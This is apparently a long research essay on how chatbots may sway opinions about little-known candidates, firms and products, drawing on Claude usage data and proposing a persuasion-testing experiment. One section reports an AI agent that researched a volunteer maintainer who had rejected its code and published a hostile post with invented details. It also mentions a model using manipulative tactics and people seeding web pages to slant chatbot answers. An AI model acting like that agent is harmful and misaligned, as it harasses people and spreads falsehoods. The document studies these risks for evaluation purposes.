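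Records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, are more specific. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Anthropic also published its own figures before and after the November midterm elections, in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | What counted | Share of US Claude conversations | Source |
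|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% | Free Systems |
| A week in September | Touched on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | Anthropic |
| A week in September | About elections or voting | 0.51% | Anthropic |
| A week in September | Asked whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% | Anthropic |
| Election Day | Touched on politics | About 10% | Anthropic |
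| Election Day | About elections or voting | Over 5% | Anthropic |

The first two rows differ by a factor of ten mainly because the second uses a much broader definition of politics. Requests for a voting decision were rare in September on any definition, making up about one in 50 conversations about elections, or around 25 of the 250,000 conversations Anthropic examined. Free Systems similarly found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation.

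These figures support the sceptics, but they are averages, and what people asked for varied by contest. Anthropic reports that in the midterms most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote.

People asked chatbots for the most help with the election contests they probably knew least about, which is the best evidence for treating unfamiliar targets as an exception. Many of these contests also give voters no party label to rely on, which is when Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade. The voters most open to persuasion may therefore also be the most likely to ask a chatbot how to vote.

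Although people are more likely to ask, a single judge may still come up in only a handful of conversations. Claude's users also may not be typical of voters.

People ask chatbots more about politics when an election is near. Free Systems estimates that the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20% in states with a May primary, relative to states that voted later. By Election Day, the share about elections or voting was about ten times its level in the September sample. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people's attitudes tend to be hard to change. This applies better to Donald Trump than to Keller, because an engaged voter may have fixed views about the president and none about a candidate for judge. Asking about the candidate suggests that the voter has no view yet. A reader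 who commented on the Free Systems analysis similarly argued that people presumably ask about things they aren't yet confident about, so the answers may affect their preferences more than information that someone else chose to show them.

Some voters use AI to research unfamiliar candidates. In *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Californian describes uploading a ballot to Claude because there were 61 candidates for governor, as well as candidates in less prominent races. The voter finished the ballot in under half an hour. A voter in Baltimore asked AI for bullet points on every candidate and spent an hour on research that had taken about 20 hours the time before. Reporters looked for people who used AI this way, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

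There is much less evidence about products, firms and doctors. In the Claude data, home furnishing was about as common a topic as politics, and vehicles were slightly less common. Some of those conversations must have involved brands the user had never heard of, but others may have been about where to put a sofa or what was causing a strange engine noise. People probably also use chatbots to look up unknown tradespeople or prospective landlords, as they have long done with search engines, but these topic shares don't show how often.

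### When only a page or two exists

A chatbot answers questions about people and companies partly from its training and partly from web pages it finds when asked. Training stops at a fixed date, so on its own it is of little use for a new candidate or product. Anthropic tested two Claude models on more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms, and they searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. What a voter learns about Keller therefore depends heavily on which pages about her exist that week.

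A search for Maria Keller may find only her own website and one report in a local newspaper, while a search for a famous senator may find hundreds of articles from outlets that disagree with each other. If the report on Keller confuses her with someone of the same name, the search may find nothing that contradicts it.

A glowing page could change a chatbot's rating of a politician much more when there are few other pages about them. Suppose fair pages would support a rating of 50, and someone with an interest in the outcome adds a page that would support 90. If a chatbot gave every page equal weight, it would rate a senator with 49 fair pages at 50.8, and Keller, with one fair page, at 70. This is only an illustration, because real chatbots don't weigh pages equally. They may discount a candidate's own website, or tell the user that they found very little.

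The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have begun publishing more material online in forms that chatbots handle well. Yamil Velez, the political scientist who worked on the eight-week experiment, thinks current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. A good candidate who dislikes publicity could therefore lose out even if nobody tries to mislead voters.

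Publishing material to influence AI answers is called generative engine optimisation. Velez and colleagues list biased sources among the routes that could have larger effects than those they measured. Publishing such material doesn't require control of the chatbot, as hidden instructions do, so a candidate, a supplement company or a competitor could try it. AI also makes the material cheap to produce. Promotional writing was one of the four most common topics in the Claude data that Free Systems analysed. Each of the four accounted for more than 3.5% of American conversations, at least seven times the share for politics. Most of that writing is presumably ordinary advertising, but some of it will become the only description of a new business that a chatbot can find.

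The person asking can't easily judge how much evidence an answer is based on. In the updating model, a message based on one page should get less weight than one based on 50 pages. But a chatbot can write three confident-sounding paragraphs from either, and the reader may give both the same weight. Links to sources help if people open them. The voter in Baltimore checked some, while a voter in Atlanta who used ChatGPT to find the most libertarian candidate admitted to feeling lazy and wasn't sure everything in the answer was correct.

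Mistakes can also spread further through a chatbot than through word of mouth. If a neighbour confuses Keller with somebody else, a few friends may believe it, and another neighbour's opposite mistake may balance it out. But everyone who asks the same chatbot about her may get an answer based on the same two pages, and so make the same mistake about her.

Answers about obscure targets may be the easiest to distort but also the easiest to correct, provided someone notices the problem. If Keller discovers the false report and the newspaper publishes an accurate article, the false report would shrink from half of the record to a third. A senator would need dozens of new articles to change the balance that much. In the example above, one more fair page about Keller would lower her inflated rating from 70 to about 63, while one more page about the senator would hardly change anything. People who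 asked before the correction will keep the impression they got unless they ask again.

### An attack written by an AI agent

In February 2026, an AI agent (a program that can carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, who describes the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code. The agent had submitted a change under the name MJ Rathbun, and Shambaugh had closed the request.

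The agent then researched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and published a post accusing him of prejudice against AI, insecurity and protecting his own position. Shambaugh writes that the post left out relevant context and presented invented details as fact. The agent later published a second post.

The attack on Shambaugh is relevant here because few people outside his field would have known his name. He expected that a person who found the post would be confused but might ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He was more worried that an employer might ask a chatbot to review his job application and get back a summary that treated the accusations as true.

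His account gives no sign that this had happened. The case shows that software can add a hostile page to an ordinary person's record at almost no cost, but it doesn't show that the page changed anyone's opinion of him. His record also filled up quickly because he wrote about the attack himself, so a chatbot asked about him would now probably find his side of the story too. Someone without a blog or an audience would have had more trouble getting a reply into the search results.

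How independently the agent acted is less clear. Shambaugh first thought a human had most likely not told it to write the post, though nobody knew then who was running it. One of his later posts is called *The Operator Came Forward*, so the agent's owner did eventually emerge. For the person under attack, whether a human told the agent to write the post matters mostly for holding someone responsible, because a reader who finds the page would get the same first impression either way.

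It is also unclear how often this happens. In November 2026, nine months after the attack, Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's post and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment or intimidation. He expected such uses to become more common, but one well-documented case isn't enough to show whether he is right.

### What else people have to go on

Most people who ask a chatbot about a product will see other information before they buy it. They may read customer reviews on the product page or hear from a friend who has tried the product. In the updating model, either can change a new impression a lot. Reviews are less helpful if the shopper reads only an AI summary of them.

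Experience is an even stronger check on a chatbot's advice, when people can get it. Someone who buys a badly designed lamp on a chatbot's recommendation will notice the problem the first evening. Experience is a weaker check on advice about surgeons, because patients often can't tell whether a different surgeon would have done better. And people who avoid a product because of a chatbot's bad advice don't learn that the advice was bad, as in the bean game that Fazio and colleagues studied.

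In many of these cases, little depends on the answer. A person who picks the second-best note-taking app loses almost nothing, so they have little reason to spend an afternoon checking. It makes sense to rely on a quick answer for such choices and to look further before an operation or a large investment. But an error that barely affects each customer can still seriously harm the firm, because it loses all of those customers.

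What users ask a chatbot also limits how far it can sway them. Voters interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer mostly asked which candidates fitted values they already had. One wanted the most libertarian candidate, and another asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups. David Rand, an AI persuasion researcher at Cornell, warns that chatbots tend to mirror their users' biases, describing candidates through the voter's own outlook. That reduces the risk of a chatbot giving someone new values, but it can still match them with the wrong candidate, since a voter who trusts it to find the most libertarian one has no independent idea of who that is.

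Better source material helps with this. Before a school board election, Rand uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked an AI which candidates best matched his values, so the answer was based on what the candidates had said. Friends who were more involved in local politics agreed with his reasoning. Velez would like tools to rely on a verified database of candidates' positions instead of whatever is on the internet. Someone would have to build and maintain it for thousands of minor offices, and a similar database is unlikely to cover every roofer and supplement.

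The strongest argument for these tools is that people might otherwise know nothing. Velez says few voters will spend hours at the county clerk's office researching candidates. He says that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search instead, but that AI tools are becoming more accurate. An accurate answer about Keller will still move a voter's opinion of her a long way, just as a false one would. Without the chatbot, that voter might have left the council race blank or chosen based on the sound of her name.

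## How to test persuasion about unfamiliar targets

To test both the movement claim and the correction claim, researchers would have to give the same message about a target to people who know it and people who don't, and then try to undo the effect. None of the studies described so far did all of this, but researchers have tried most parts separately.

### Teaching people about a candidate

Comparing Maria Keller with immigration can't settle the movement claim, because they differ in much more than familiarity. A better comparison uses two invented council candidates, Keller and Daniel Marsh, with each recipient randomly assigned to learn about one of them. For five days, recipients spend ten minutes a day reading short news items about their candidate and answering questions on them. On the sixth day, every message is about Keller. By then, half of the recipients know her fairly well, while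 the other half have spent the same 50 minutes on Marsh and have never heard of her. Both halves are judging the same person, so if the message moves one half further, the reason is probably what they learned beforehand.

*Seeing Something New* (Jang and Kim, 2013), a precedent from consumer research, used repetition and elaboration (getting people to think more deeply about information) to form attitudes to new brands in unfamiliar product categories.

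The lessons should contain as much good news about Keller as bad, so that opinions of her become firmer but stay near the middle of the scale. They should also leave out the facts in the later message, so that those facts are new to both halves.

Fifty minutes of lessons can't replace twenty years of hearing about immigration, so even if the two halves moved equally far, the movement claim could still be true of people with much more knowledge. Including one national policy as well would give a rough guide to how far long-standing opinions move.

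It would be easier to use real candidates and ask people how much they know about them. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) explains why the timing of that question matters. Asking before the message can change how people react to it, since someone who has just admitted knowing nothing about Keller may read more carefully. Asking afterwards is no better, because by then they have learned something about her from the message.

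Blackwell and colleagues discuss an experiment in Kenya that tested whether campaign speeches about land work better on people who feel their land rights are insecure. The experimenters randomly chose whether to ask people about land rights before or after the speech. Even so, the data can't show whether insecurity makes the speech more or less effective unless researchers make assumptions about how the question affects people. In practice the problem may often be small, because other researchers found similar results whether they asked just before the experiment or in an earlier survey. Giving lessons about Keller at random avoids the problem entirely, since the researchers already know who has learned about Keller.

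### The message, the correction and the choice

After the lessons, the test would run as follows:

1. Recipients chat with an AI about cooking (the control group), read a text about Keller, or discuss her with an AI. The text and the AI argue for her to half of their recipients and against her to the other half.
2. Some of the recipients who got a message then get a retraction, some get a message arguing the other way, and the rest get neither.
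3. Everyone rates Keller and makes a choice with money at stake.
4. A month later, everyone rates her again.
5. The researchers explain the experiment.

The text has to contain the same facts as the conversation, which is hard because conversations vary. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants stop after two turns for the same fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven. One solution is to write up the claims the chatbot made to one person in plain prose and give that to another. The second person gets the same facts without the chatbot's tone or answers to their own questions. This works well for one model, but a company comparing several models should write a single fact sheet and restrict every model to it.

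People may warm to Keller slightly just because they have spent ten minutes on her. A test with only favourable messages would wrongly count this as persuasion, so it helps to include messages arguing against her too. Using both also shows whether bad impressions are harder to correct than good ones.

The opposing message needs its own control group, which hears the case against Keller without having heard the case for her. Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories lacked this comparison. A retraction that only withdraws the earlier claims doesn't need its own control group, because people who never heard those claims are a suitable comparison.

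Researchers can't easily set up a choice with money at stake for an invented candidate without further deception. A little-known real product makes this easier, because they can let participants choose between a packet of tea from a small company and its price in cash. Some participants should choose before they rate the tea, because rating it first could make their choice match the rating more closely than it would in a shop. *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, which covers three large field studies, reports that the correlation between intentions to buy and later purchases was 58% greater among consumers who had taken a survey than among similar consumers who hadn't.

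### Three quantities

The results give three quantities:

total effect = AI conversation − control

AI increment = AI conversation − matched text

residual effect = AI conversation followed by retraction − control

Dividing the residual effect by the total effect gives the share that remains. The ratings below are invented, and all the messages are favourable.

| Invented example | Unfamiliar target | Familiar target |
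|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 50 |
| Matched text | 62 | 52 |
| AI conversation | 68 | 55 |
| AI conversation, then retraction | 54 | 51 |
| **Total effect** | 18 | 5 |
| **AI increment** | 6 | 3 |
| **Residual effect, in points** | 4 | 1 |
| **Residual effect, as a share** | 22% | 20% |

The movement claim clearly holds in this example. Whether opinions of the unfamiliar target are harder to correct than opinions of the familiar one depends on the measure. After the retraction, the remaining effect is four times as large in points for the unfamiliar target, but almost the same as a share of the original effect. The correction claim is about the share, so these results don't support it, although a candidate would care more about the points.

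Whether the AI increment is larger for the unfamiliar target also depends on the measure. It is twice as large in absolute terms, but makes up only a third of the total effect, compared with three fifths for the familiar target. Researchers should therefore choose their measures before they see the data.

The limits of a scale can also change which target appears to gain more. Suppose a message raises the share of people who would vote for Keller from 50% to 60%, and the share who would vote for a popular senator from 90% to 95%. Keller gains more percentage points, but her odds rise only from 1 to 1.5, while the senator's more than double, from 9 to 19. No statistical adjustment can determine which comparison is right. It is better to choose targets that both start near the middle of the scale, which is another reason to balance the lessons.

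### When asking creates an opinion

Most AI persuasion experiments ask people for their opinion before showing them the message. When the target is unfamiliar, the question may lead people to form an opinion on the spot and then try to be consistent with it. The question's wording can also affect later opinions. In *The reactive effect of pretesting in attitude change research* (1980), an experiment with 203 undergraduates, a questionnaire with positive statements counteracted negative feelings that would otherwise have developed later.

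Researchers who ask first usually do so for precision, because knowing where each person started reduces the noise from differences between people. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found across six studies that asking first tended to give the same results as asking only afterwards, with much more precision (*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*).

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated the comparison with 13,163 Americans in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. Measuring opinions twice reduced the estimated effects by about 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%), but roughly halved the standard errors. They still recommend measuring twice for most experiments. A later version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends it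 for "many" experiments.

In simulations by Jordan and colleagues, with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and about 400 people, a study that asked people's opinions only afterwards would detect the effect 52% of the time, compared with 89% for one that also asked beforehand. With about 1,600 people, both would nearly always detect it, and asking only afterwards would estimate its size slightly more accurately. Jordan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask only afterwards when the sample and the effect are both large and the exact size of the effect matters, which is often the case in AI persuasion tests.

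Their topics were all existing policy issues, such as foreign aid and genetically modified food, so it is unknown whether asking first would reduce effects more for unfamiliar targets. If it did, a test that always asked first would underestimate the difference in effects between unfamiliar and familiar targets. Asking first would probably also improve precision less for unfamiliar targets, because ratings that people make up on the spot are poor predictors of their later answers.

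A Solomon four-group design measures the effect of asking recipients to rate Keller beforehand. Half of them give this rating and half don't, and within each half, some get the message and some don't.

| Invented example | With message | Without message | Effect of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked beforehand | 64 | 51 | 13 |
| Not asked beforehand | 68 | 50 | 18 |

Asking people to rate the target first reduced the effect by 5 points. For Keller, the 18-point estimate is more useful, because people who ask a chatbot about a candidate haven't usually just rated her on a scale. The researchers would need the same four groups for the familiar target to see whether asking first matters more when people know nothing about the target.

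Running the whole test this way would double the number of groups. A reasonable compromise is to ask most people for their opinion only afterwards and use a smaller Solomon comparison as a check. Everyone should also have a "no opinion" option.

Researchers can recover some of the lost precision without mentioning Keller by measuring each person's general tendency to like or dislike things. *Attitudes Without Objects* (Hepler and Albarracín, 2013) provides a 16-item questionnaire for this. The gain in precision depends on how well the questionnaire predicts ratings of Keller. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the standard error by only about 5%, and a correlation of 0.8 by 40%. Ratings of other invented candidates might be better predictors, but collecting them could also give people practice at judging candidates.

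### Invented targets or obscure ones

If researchers invent the target, they can be sure nobody has heard of it, and they decide which facts about it are true. They can also retract a claim without any doubt that it was false. Above all, they can argue against an invented candidate without harming anyone.

The disadvantage of invented targets is that a truthful chatbot soon runs out of things to say about them, as perhaps happened with DeepMind's supplements. Researchers can fix this by writing a longer record for each target, such as several years of votes, projects and complaints for Keller.

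Even invented names can affect ratings. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each real product or organisation in their study an invented twin with a similar name. Psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, became "Psyllyer humb". Language models rated the twins of well-regarded items 0.79 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than the twins of badly regarded ones. People may also pick up such hints from a name, so researchers should test names on a separate group and assign them to candidates at random.

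Real but obscure targets, such as the packet of tea, test behaviour better than invented ones, and a chatbot can search for information about them as it would in daily life. But some recipients will already know them, and an attack on a real roofing company could drive away its customers. The main test should therefore use several invented targets, with a few real products as a check. With only one invented candidate, an unusually likeable or suspicious biography could decide the result.

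### How many people it takes

The experiment has to detect a difference between two effects, which takes far more people than detecting one effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the requirement is roughly

people per group = 31 × (standard deviation ÷ difference in effects)²

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20. In the earlier example, the total effects differ by 13 points, so about 75 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The AI increments differ by only 3 points, as do the residual effects, so detecting either of those differences would take about 1,400 people per group.

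Shares are even harder to estimate, because they involve dividing by a small effect. With 1,400 people per group, the 95% margin of error for the unfamiliar target's 22% would be about 7 percentage points. For the familiar target's 20%, it would be about 27 points, because the total effect there is only 5 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take around 10,000 people per group. A fairly small test could therefore settle the movement claim but provide very little evidence about the correction claim.

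Having each person judge several targets would help, as it did in Cohen's experiments with fictional politicians. But one round can change how people respond in the next, which is called carryover. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers designs in which each person gets two treatments in random order. In these designs, averaging the rounds gives the true effect plus half of the difference in carryover between the two orders.

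Suppose recipients discuss Keller with a persuasive chatbot in one round, and in the other round chat about cooking before rating a different candidate. If the persuasive chat makes them more critical and lowers their next rating by 4 points, while the cooking chat has no such effect, the study will measure a true effect of 18 points as 20.

Researchers often test for carryover and combine the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unreliable, because the test is usually worse at detecting carryover than the experiment is at detecting the main effect. They recommend justifying the assumption of no carryover in advance and reporting how much carryover would overturn the conclusion. When they did this for published studies, many of the conclusions held up. The first round is a valid experiment by itself, so researchers can always fall back on it. Similar caution makes sense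 for the Solomon design, where a small study could easily miss a real effect of asking first.

### Can a language model play someone who knows nothing?

A company could have language models play the recipients instead of recruiting thousands of people. It would tell each model to play, say, a retired teacher who has never heard of Keller, and have a chatbot try to persuade that model. This is cheap, but models are bad at pretending not to know something.

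Lee and colleagues tested this with five models from Google and OpenAI, 178 real items and 145,560 ratings. When they told a model that its character had never heard of an item and then asked if the character knew it, the answer was no all 96 times for each of two models. The models still rated well-regarded real items 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts.

For badly regarded items, the average difference was close to zero, so a company that checked only the average would have missed two opposite biases. When asked questions such as how safe the items were, models rated real household chemicals and food additives with documented hazards 0.36 points lower than their twins. They rated real companies and civic organisations with bad records 0.44 points higher than their twins.

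The experiment shows that telling a model it has never heard of something isn't enough to make it rate a real item as it would an invented one. It doesn't prove that the models were using hidden knowledge in every case, because there was no human comparison and real names may sound more natural than invented ones.

Other papers also describe models using knowledge that the people they simulate wouldn't have. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models told to act as fifth-grade pupils got 96% to 98% of answers right on a test where real pupils got 69%. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), for example, a character who didn't understand Spanish would respond to the content of a Spanish sentence. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a possible remedy. A supervising model estimates how likely the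 simulated person would be to know a fact, and lets the character use it only that often. Its developers are still exploring the idea.

Using invented targets greatly reduces the risk that a model already knows about the target, but it doesn't make the model change its opinion by a realistic amount. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Thousand Faces*, created 1,000 simulated people with detailed backgrounds and tried the same persuasion methods on them and on three older sets of simulated people. With one model playing the recipients, the simplest method succeeded 20% of the time on the new set and 78% to 99% of the time on the others. When a different model played the new recipients and also judged success, the rate was 5%. The sets also had different rules for what counted as success. A success rate therefore means little without knowing who the recipients were and what counted as persuading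 them.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than with real participants, probably because the simulated users behaved differently. So simulated recipients could distort measurements of the persuader's behaviour too. Simulated recipients are useful for finding confusing instructions or checking whether the text and the conversation contain the same facts, but the estimates have to come from real people.

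### The debriefing is also a retraction

Researchers who give participants false information have to tell them afterwards what was false. This debriefing is a retraction, so if retractions don't fully undo the effect of false information, debriefings probably don't either. In a test with a real surgeon or roofer, some participants could be left with a slightly worse opinion of an innocent person even after a careful explanation.

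The one-month follow-up makes this worse, because debriefing participants on the first day would interfere with the later measurement, while delaying it would leave them misinformed for a month. With invented targets, the delay does little harm, because nobody can vote against Keller or avoid buying from her. Researchers should still tell participants at the start that some of the material may be untrue and that they will learn the details later, and get their consent. That warning might make participants trust the messages less, but every group would get it.

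A debriefing about Keller can also go further than an ordinary correction by explaining that she doesn't exist. Even then, a bad story about her might leave people thinking slightly less of council candidates in general. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood. Researchers could measure how well a debriefing works by randomly assigning people to different versions and then asking what they think of similar targets. Anyone who still seemed affected could get a fuller explanation.

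### What the results should change

Suppose the total effect is much larger for unfamiliar targets, but the AI conversation persuades people no more than the matched text does. The risk would then come from one-sided information in general, and a leaflet or website could have the same effect. This result would give a company little reason to treat a new model as more dangerous, and a weaker model with the same facts would be no safer. It would be more useful to show users how few sources an answer relies on, or to have chatbots look for opposing evidence before describing someone obscure.

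This conclusion needs some care because a matched text removes the advantage AI gets from producing a lot of material quickly, which Hackenburg and colleagues identified in 2026. If a chatbot finds or invents 40 claims about Keller in ten minutes and researchers put them all into a leaflet, the leaflet contains the AI's work. To measure that contribution, researchers could add a leaflet that a person researched and wrote in the same ten minutes.

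If the AI increment is larger for unfamiliar targets, tests on political issues underestimate how persuasive models can be, and companies that set a threshold for persuasion should test models on both. A larger increment wouldn't by itself show that a model had crossed Google's threshold, which is about severe harm in high-stakes contexts. An unknown investment fund would be a better target for testing that threshold than a council candidate.

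The correction results matter most for companies that plan to deal with manipulation after release. A company that monitors its chatbot can find slanted answers and stop them. But if much of the effect survives a retraction, stopping them protects future users better than those who have already formed an opinion, and companies would have a stronger reason to test before release.

### Is it worth the trouble?

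A reasonable objection to adding unfamiliar targets to persuasion tests is that the tests would need many people. Eight groups of 1,400, four for each level of familiarity, come to 11,200 people, slightly more than in the DeepMind study. Most would have to return for several sessions, and some would drop out, perhaps more often from one group than another. The total doesn't include the people needed to test opposing messages or to estimate the shares precisely.

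The stakes are also low for any single target. A company with limited money for safety tests might reasonably test for risks from cyberattacks or biological weapons before testing persuasion about council elections. And if each laboratory invents its own candidates, their results won't be comparable, as they could be if the laboratories all asked about a shared topic such as the minimum wage.

The cost is the easiest of these to reduce. A company that already tests persuasion on political issues could add one set of invented targets, with control, text, AI and retraction groups, and leave out the lessons. This simpler test couldn't show that familiarity caused any difference, but it would show how persuasive the model is about something its users have never heard of. An independent institute could run the full experiment once, since the basic effect of familiarity probably won't change with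 every new model.

Small harms to thousands of obscure people and firms could add up. This is a good reason to measure the effect, but not to prioritise it over weapons.

Laboratories could make results comparable by sharing a collection of invented targets, each with a full record, a matched text and a retraction. They would have to keep some targets private and replace them regularly, because future models might otherwise learn about the published ones in training.

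A first round of testing could show whether to repeat the test for every model. If the models that are most persuasive about immigration are also the most persuasive about Keller, the political tests already rank them well enough, and an occasional check with unfamiliar targets would be enough. If the order is different, a company that tests only on political issues could release a model without noticing that it is unusually persuasive about unfamiliar people.
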